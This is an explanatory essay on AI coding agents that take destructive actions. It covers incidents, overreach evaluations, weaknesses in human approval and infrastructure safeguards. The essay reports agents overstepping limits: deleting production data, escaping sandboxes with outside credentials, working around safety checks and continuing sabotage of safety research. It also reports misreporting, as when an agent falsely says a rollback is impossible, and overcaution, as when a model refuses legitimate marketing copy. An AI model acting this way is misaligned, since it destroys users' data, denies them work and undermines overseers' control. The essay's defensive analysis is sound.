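An agent can't find out what a user wants by checking the system. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and listing branches couldn't have revealed whether they did.

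The same rule applies to asking, except that c is usually larger, because the user has to notice the question and the agent may have to wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user meant only the local branches, and restoring the shared ones would take an hour. Going ahead would then lose 12 minutes on average, so a question that takes five minutes is worth asking. The agent can also reduce the delay by deleting the old local branches, which the request covers either way, and asking only about the shared ones.

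Asking only helps if the agent notices that the request leaves something open, and models can read permission into requests that don't give it. Anthropic tested the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as consent to the new one.

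The reviewer has instructions against this kind of mistake, such as to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not an order. Anthropic tried changing the instructions further but found no version that fixed the problem without making the reviewer worse overall. An agent that also has a task to finish may well interpret permission even more broadly than a reviewer that only judges the action.

### How developers measure overreach

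Developers usually publish safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 described incidents such as the borrowed GitHub token. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built two tests specifically to check whether the model acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal.

In the first, the model takes over a half-finished job in a production environment simulated by another model, which makes up the result of each command. The job is difficult to complete without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. A run fails as "destructive" if the model takes a harmful or very risky step that nobody authorised, and as "ineffective" if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution. Without the second category, a model that refused every job would get a perfect score.

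Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the card, gives total failure rates of 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. These totals include both destructive and ineffective runs, so some of the improvement may come from models giving up less often. The test can't measure whether a model asks for help at the right time, because there is nobody to ask.

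For the second test, Anthropic collected logs of real internal Claude Code sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or stopping jobs. It cut each log just before that action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever model the log came from, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model that was. In the online summary, its rate of destructive actions is 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, but these figures are approximate readings from a chart.

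All of these rates are below 50%, even though a model had acted destructively at each of the chosen points. Given the same information, a model usually did something else on another attempt. A single accident is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would normally do in that situation.

Mythos Preview did worse on a different test, in which outside testers gave models a log where an agent had already begun to undermine AI safety research. The later of two pre-release versions continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. A model that is less likely to start something harmful can still be more likely to continue it when it is already in the model's history.

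A lower rate of reckless actions also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Mythos Preview had a lower rate than earlier models, but Anthropic recorded more incidents with it, mainly because people used it for more kinds of work. According to the online summary, someone asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all evaluations for all users despite specific warnings to be careful.

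Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate just under that limit, a company whose agents produced a million outputs a day would have nearly 100 such incidents daily.

Progress since Mythos Preview has been uneven. Anthropic found that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 then scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's overall behaviour assessment, and still sometimes acted destructively to reach a user's goal. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model as much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions.

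The newest figures measure whether models stay within their limits, not whether they destroy anything. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
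|---|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall is large, but such rates depend heavily on the design of the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks that Anthropic built after the July incidents, yet it crossed the boundary in a fifth of these scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

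Newer models from other companies don't always do better either. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on outsiders much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why training may favour going ahead

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Suppose a task leaves out a detail, nobody is there to answer questions, and a program awards one point if the finished work passes its tests and nothing otherwise. An agent that stops to ask scores nothing. An agent that goes ahead with a 30% chance of guessing the detail scores 0.3 points on average, and even a 1% chance gives it a higher average score than asking.

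The scoring can change this. If a wrong guess loses nine points and stopping still earns nothing, going ahead pays only when

q − 9(1 − q) > 0

where q is the chance of guessing correctly. This requires q to be above 90%. The program also has to notice the damage before it can subtract points for it. The benchmark in Rahman and colleagues' study didn't, since it scored a run as solved although the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment.

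Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias when its training included more tasks that reward giving up. This is the most direct evidence that such pressures affect real models, but it covers only one model, and Anthropic measured how the model reasoned about evidence, not how often it asked a question or destroyed something.

Training can also make models less reckless. The most severe incidents with Mythos Preview all involved earlier versions, before what *Reckless Agentic Behavior* calls the most effective training interventions. But such training risks making a model too cautious to be useful. When Anthropic examined the conversations in which Mythos Preview departed furthest from the company's written principles, excessive caution was the more common of the two problems it found. In one conversation, the model refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product.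 However, Opus 4.8 had fewer reckless actions and fewer needless refusals than Opus 4.7, which suggests that a model can become less reckless without refusing more.

Whether a model checks or goes ahead may depend partly on how much it reasons before it acts. Anthropic's researchers strengthened patterns in Mythos Preview's internal activity that correspond to particular emotions or traits. According to the online summary, strengthening patterns linked to being peaceful or relaxed made the model reason less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns linked to frustration, or to a cautious and perfectionist character, made it reason more and act destructively less often. In unaltered runs, the patterns linked to positive emotions were also stronger than usual just before destructive actions.

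Better estimates of p and L won't prevent every destructive action. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as violations while carrying them out. In those cases it already had the information that a check or a question would have provided.

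## Why people let a wrong diagnosis through

When an agent acts on a false belief, a person may still have a chance to catch the mistake. Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before it runs, and companies often have someone review an agent's finished work. People miss many mistakes in both roles, sometimes even when the evidence is on their screen.

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's incorrect advice. For example, a developer might overlook a bug the agent didn't flag, or approve a deletion because the agent misidentified the database as a test copy.

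### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students using a simple flight simulator had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

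| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. This is a good trade if all mistakes do about the same harm, but with an agent, one wrongly approved deletion can do more harm than many hours of saved work can offset.

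The students relied on the machine even though they tended to underestimate it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Their attention was also divided. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In the simulator, the competing manual task was using the joystick. A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code is in much the same position.

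Grigorev wrote that he had over-relied on his agent, which describes what he did better than it explains why. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misrepresent their causes and lead to remedies that don't work. They note that organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Having a second crew member made no measurable difference to how often students followed wrong instructions or missed unannounced events. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling students beforehand that they must verify them. Students who had both kinds of error explained to them in advance followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed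 just as many unannounced events.

The result for pairs is a reason for caution about peer review, which Amazon made mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage. A second engineer may well do better than the students' co-pilots, who were also solving multiplication problems. But a reviewer who sees only the command and a colleague's approval has little more information than the colleague had.

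Professional pilots make errors of commission too. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire alarm. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although they could have checked five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

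### Programmers checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had defects that made the supplied checks fail, and two had silent defects, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

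Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but their extra checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's function for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this. A participant had to try something like a $50 charge with a $50 refund, for which the function would return $50 instead of zero.

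In 23 cases, participants' extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five cases they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Knowing Python helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no clear difference, so delegating a lot of work to agents doesn't seem to be enough to make people better at checking it.

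A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, which one participant gave as the reason for not putting in more effort. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The participants' high confidence is harder to explain by low effort, because those who thought the work not worth checking could have rated their confidence low.

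Effort also matters in other work with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Approving an agent's command usually takes one click, while checking whether its account of the system is right may take several minutes.

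### What approval rates can show

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company took this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. That may be true, but the figure alone is poor evidence for it, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Suppose an agent asks for approval to run 1,000 commands, ten of which would do serious damage. One reviewer reads them all and refuses those ten, along with 20 harmless ones because they prefer another approach. A second reviewer refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the second reviewer usually stops none of the dangerous ones.

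Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they don't accept everything an agent proposes. The higher rejection rate for plans than for commands fits the idea that people read plans but approve commands without reading them. It doesn't measure how often they do this, because users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer a different design, or realise on reading the plan that their request left something out, but they rarely have a reason to refuse a command that lists a folder.

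Reviewing an agent's plan also may not reveal that the agent has misunderstood the system. Grigorev, for example, found his agent's case for using Terraform logical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But an agent can exactly follow a sensible plan that is based on a factual error, and the person approving the plan may believe the same error.

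People differ in how carefully they say they review agents' permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

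However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they could approve most requests and still use good judgement on the few that matter. Researchers can test this by planting a request they know is dangerous.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing how people and auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, respond to dangerous commands. It published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then gave the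 same commands to auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
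| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have stopped few of the commands that the check missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also looked less alarming to people.

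Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already handled 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early on.

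With so many testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only a couple of percentage points. The figure is much less certain for developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. Someone who sees a command to delete their own company's database has more reason to stop and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

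Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the check. It chose to report how many dangerous commands the check blocked, but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked in the same sessions. By that measure, a check that blocked every command would score 100%, though this one probably didn't, because an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees in the March tests. But those were different actions, and the company has changed the check since.

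Data from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting production data, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

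People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

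Several differences could explain this. The requests in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so refusing was a normal part of the job, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous request among many routine ones. Yan's sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires.

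The actions in Yan's study were also milder, and people may have wanted some of them. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Together, the two studies suggest that the human error rate depends a great deal on what the request looks like and how often a request should be refused.

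### Approving a command and accepting a diagnosis

Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester could have caught them just by reading them. But an agent that has misread a system often proposes a command that looks reasonable. Whoever approves the command also accepts the agent's account of the system, perhaps without considering it.

Sometimes a reviewer can spot a mistake from the command alone. A reviewer could have stopped the PocketOS deletion without knowing which environment the volume belonged to, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But Grigorev had asked for a deletion, so `terraform destroy` didn't look wrong. To catch the mistake, he needed to know which state file was in the folder.

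The Wisp agent's command named the production database, but the agent described the command as a read-only check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. That preference is sensible, but a reviewer who followed it and believed the agent's description would have approved the Wisp command.

The students in the flight simulator had an easier job in one respect, because they could check the aid's instructions against reliable gauges on the same screen. Someone reviewing a permission request often sees only the command and the agent's reason for it. Asking the agent to explain further doesn't provide an independent check, because its answer is likely to start from the same false belief.

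Practitioners seem partly aware of this. In the same survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 63% had sometimes doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. Several interviewees said they understood only what they could observe, such as changed files and logs. One interviewee had approved an action expecting a particular result, but the agent did something else.

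*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide when they can see what led up to a request. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the full invoice rows into the file.

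Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a limit the user had set. Each of the four groups of volunteers saw a different amount of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
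| Those details, the user's limits and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

For the invoices, the statement in the last row was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The statement didn't cover whether this was allowed.

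Much of the apparent carelessness in the first row was probably due to missing information, since reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the limits and the log. Whether the combined statement helped further is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

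In these scenarios an attacker had misled the agent, but a reviewer faces the same difficulty when the agent has made the mistake on its own. The source of the facts matters more in that case, because a summary written by a mistaken agent could make its mistake more convincing. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a record of what the agent's tools had done and ignored the agent's own description. But such a record can't supply a fact that nobody looked up, such as whether PocketOS's staging and production environments shared a volume.

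### Whether human review is worth keeping

A person may know things about a system that nobody has written down. Only Grigorev, for instance, could have remembered that the archive came from his old computer. When an agent no longer has to ask for approval, the person loses the chance to use that knowledge to stop it.

Even weak review can be worth the time it takes. In the earlier example of an agent about to empty a table of orders, a 2% chance that the agent was connected to production made the expected loss 48 minutes. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of such mistakes would spend perhaps 16 seconds reading and save 6.5 minutes on average.

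But this calculation assumes that the reviewer has some chance of noticing the mistake. If the request shows the command but not the database address, that chance may be close to zero, and approval then gives almost no protection. The reviewer may not realise this. Participants in Yan's study felt about equally in control under all the permission systems, including one that blocked clearly less overreach than per-action approval did.

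In that system, people could set a rule in advance for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the final decision to them. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the user's request, they approved it 67% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when the machines fail. On this view, a developer who has approved an agent's database commands for a year may no longer know the database well enough to notice a bad one. Some of their evidence comes from quite different uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose this kind of knowledge.

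They still want people to review the machine's work. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and displays that help a reviewer catch up with what the agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and give them chances to keep up their skills. Most of these proposals still need testing with agents, and the "Verify" label in Skitka's experiment shows that a plausible reminder can have no effect.

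In the article that reported the August experiment, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It had written in March that the automated check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully examined every action, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

The evidence is much stronger against asking developers to approve every command than against asking them to approve a few important ones. The median time with the best display in the invoice study was 33 seconds. At that rate, 100 requests would take 55 minutes of a developer's day, and five would take less than three minutes. A developer who saw only five would also be less likely to treat them as routine.

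Whatever chooses the five can also misread the system. If a filter had sorted the Wisp command by its name, it would probably have let `migrate diff` through as a read-only check, and nobody would have seen the request.

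## Safeguards that do not depend on the agent being right

If the agent, the filter and the reviewer all mistake a destructive command for a harmless check, the command runs. The system may still prevent data loss by rejecting the agent's credential, delaying the deletion for two days or keeping a copy elsewhere. Most of these safeguards prevent or limit the harm from the agent's action without correcting its false belief.

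### Credentials limited by environment and operation

A service refuses a command outside a key's scope however sure the agent is. How much protection this gives depends on how narrow the scopes are. Railway offers four types of token:

| Token | What it reaches | What a mistaken command could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Any of the user's projects |
| Workspace | One workspace | Any project in that workspace |
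| Project | One environment in one project | That environment |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | Whatever the approved role may change there |

OAuth is a standard way for people to let an outside application act for them. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an application can ask for the access of a viewer, a member or an administrator, so its OAuth token limits both what it may do and where. The token expires after an hour, though the application can ask for a way to renew it. These levels of access are still coarse, so if members may both change web addresses and delete volumes, a member's token can't allow one without the other.

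After the PocketOS deletion, Crane demanded tokens limited by operation, environment and resource. In *Bad Vibes*, a scathing reply to Crane, Alvim (2026) largely agrees, but asks what would stop a model from doing harm within a token's scope. Nothing would stop it. With a token that could only manage domains, the PocketOS agent couldn't have deleted the database, but it could have removed the addresses customers used to reach the service.

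A narrow token also gives little protection if the agent can find a wider one. Alvim points out that the PocketOS agent could read the token file only because it ran under the same user account as the file's owner. If the agent has its own account and only the developer's account can read the file, the operating system stops the agent from opening it. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, also recommends giving each agent a separate account, with minimal permissions and its own log.

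*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the trusted software that issues credentials, rather than the agent, must select the key for each task. Many companies already do this for their engineers, who request access and receive a credential that expires after a set time. An agent working in staging would get a staging key for the length of the task, so it wouldn't have a production key even if it mistook production for staging. It could still request a production key for a mistaken reason, and whoever approves the request might believe that reason.

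### Time to cancel a deletion

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* gives the reason: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database." Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays deleting the backups. Both accounts come from Railway itself.

With this delay, the agent can still delete the wrong volume, but somebody has two days to reverse it. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he could probably have cancelled the deletion that afternoon instead of spending Saturday rebuilding bookings from emails. A company that closed for the weekend might have missed the window, which would have ended on Sunday afternoon. The user also has to know that the delay exists. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back his database when he could.

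A delay protects only against the operation it covers. At Wisp and in the Supabase case, Prisma emptied the tables inside a database and left the disk in place, so delaying disk deletion wouldn't have helped in either case.

A safeguard also has to cover every route to the operation it protects. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already had many protections and that the agent skipped them by calling an older part of the API directly. That is accurate, but it makes the protections sound more complete than they were, since the 48-hour delay didn't cover the API, the route that programs and agents use. He also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools because it offers only a fixed set of operations. If those operations include deletion, though, an agent can still choose the wrong target.

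### Backups that the same command can't remove

Crane's and Grigorev's backups both disappeared along with the original data. Crane concluded that a real backup must be kept so that whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the backup. Alvim suspects that Railway stored the backups at another site but tied them to the volume, so the single command that deleted the volume also made them useless, despite the distance.

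Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` leaves them alone. Some are in AWS's online storage, where he turned on versioning, which preserves earlier versions of a file when somebody deletes or replaces it. He also tests every night whether he can restore the database, as he describes in the alexeyondata post:

1. At 2 a.m. AWS makes its automatic backup.
2. About an hour later, a small program creates a new database from the backup, which takes 20–30 minutes.
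3. Another program checks that the new database works by running a simple query, such as counting the rows in the `email` table.
4. If the query succeeds, the system stops the new database, so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy.

This gives Grigorev a recent copy that he can start quickly, whereas he waited 24 hours for AWS in February. He could still lose up to a day's data. The test shows only that the database answers, not that its contents are right, because counting the rows of an empty table returns zero without an error. If an agent emptied the tables at midnight, the way Prisma did at Wisp, the test could pass at 3:30 and the system would then delete the most recent good copy. Comparing the count with the previous night's would catch this. His other backups might still hold the data, provided nobody had replaced or removed them.

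An agent with an administrator's login to his AWS account could delete all of these copies. Alvim thinks a company without a copy outside its provider has no backups. Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production in his new project, which would prevent a development login from accessing production.

### Deletion protection and shared state

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS. AWS will not delete the database until somebody switches the protection off. This would probably have saved his database in February, though not necessarily the servers and network around it.

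He acknowledges that a command can remove deletion protection, so an agent with his permissions can run it too. Madden describes how easily this happens with other database tools. Their error messages often include the option that overrides a warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to make the command succeed adds it. Deletion protection is much stronger if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to change the setting.

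The change he considers most important was moving the Terraform state file from his computer to AWS's online storage. This safeguard acts much earlier than a backup does, because Terraform now starts from the same record on any computer. With a shared file in February, Terraform wouldn't have created any duplicates for the agent to clean up.

But a correct state file doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, because the file now always includes production. If the new website and the course platform share a state file, an agent that runs the command to remove the website also removes the platform. Separate state files would limit each command to one project, which is close to what the agent had originally advised.

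Finally, Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs every command himself. This still depends on a person being right, and both he and his agent misjudged the situation in February. But he now sees the list of affected resources before Terraform changes them, though he has to do work that he used to delegate.

### Removing the dangerous option

A tool can also make a particular mistake impossible. Madden, describing his own employer's product, argues that warnings don't work on agents and that Prisma should remove the dangerous commands. Prisma 8 therefore has no command to reset a database. It also has no shadow database.

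Each Prisma 8 project contains a contract, which describes the tables and fields its application needs. To plan a change, Prisma compares the old contract with the new one and doesn't connect to any database. The option that the Wisp agent misunderstood, which specified the database Prisma would empty, therefore no longer exists.

Some commands can still destroy data. One is `db update`, which changes a development database to match the contract. If this would destroy data, the command stops and lists the columns and tables that would be lost. The `-y` option accepts only the listed changes, whereas the older `--accept-data-loss` option accepted any data loss.

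An agent can still add `-y`, or run the command on the wrong database. If a contract lacked two tables that the live site used, as the migrations folder did in the Supabase case, `db update -y` on the live database would delete those tables. That would be a serious loss, but a much smaller one than emptying every table.

Each database also stores the version of the contract that it matches, and each migration states which version it starts from. If they differ, Prisma refuses to run the migration. According to Madden, this catches a wrong `.env` file or database address, but it can do so only when the two databases are at different versions:

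| Staging | Production | Migration from 13 to 14, sent to production by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Version 13 | Version 12 | Prisma refuses it |
| Version 13 | Version 13 | Prisma runs it |

The second row describes many projects just after a release, when staging and production match. The check compares versions, much as a conditional write does, and does not identify which database is live.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production password from connecting directly and running any command. In July, Prisma was planning a service for customers who host their databases with it. The service would back up the database and then run the migration, so neither the developer nor the agent would need a password that allows changes to production.

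### Written instructions or enforced limits

The agent deleted the volume even though Crane's rules forbade guessing. He concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the token system, the API and the code that carries out deletions. He also wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Alvim replied that APIs aren't supposed to prompt for confirmation, and that PocketOS could have put its own confirmation step in front of Railway's API.

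Written rules have failed other users too. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

These are single cases, but there is also experimental evidence. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 544 simulated tasks with six tools each, three with narrow powers and three with broader ones. Any of the six could do the job. To see how agents react to setbacks, the researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error.

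Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks when they still had a narrow one left to try. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10% of tasks, mostly after setbacks. It chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The researchers added a rule to the instructions of three small Qwen models, telling them to prefer the narrowest tool and to try others at the same level before moving up. This helped, but less after narrow tools had failed. Training the models on such choices worked better and cut the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65% to 27%. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of broad tools. Of two other small models trained this way, one used broad tools slightly less and the other used them more, at 61% instead of 50%.

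The tools were imaginary and the remedies were tested only on small models, so stronger models may follow such a rule more reliably. Instructions do help. In the British replay, an explicit prohibition prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks. But if a developer removes the three broad tools, no agent can choose them, no matter what it has read or how often the other tools have failed.

The usual objection to tight limits is that they also block useful work, so people get around them by granting broad access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad credentials at the start. It recommends judging a system of limits partly by how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much trouble it causes users.

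Broad access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Many people may have just kept the default settings, so this doesn't establish that they had tried narrow permissions and given up.

A refusal also pushed keril, another customer on Railway's support forum, towards a wider token than they had, as it had pascal. In *API token doesn't work*, keril reported that Railway refused a query for the user's own name and email address. The accepted solution involved an account token, the widest kind. Railway's documentation uses the same query as its first example and explains that narrower tokens can't run it. A newcomer who sensibly creates a narrow token and tries the example will be refused.

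Enforced limits can also be badly made. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes building permission checks for his own agents. Some versions were easy to skip, others locked everyone out, and each repair introduced a new hole. He compares his checks to a height-limit sign outside a car park, when he needed a steel bar.

The reply explains why people hand out keys with broad permissions, but it doesn't make a written rule any more binding. It is a good argument for making narrow keys easy to create and quick to extend, and for keeping the strictest limits for production. It also applies much less to some safeguards than to others. A token that can't delete volumes will sometimes block a legitimate deletion. A separate backup doesn't block anything, and a 48-hour delay matters only to someone who needs the data deleted sooner.

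### What an undo can't reach

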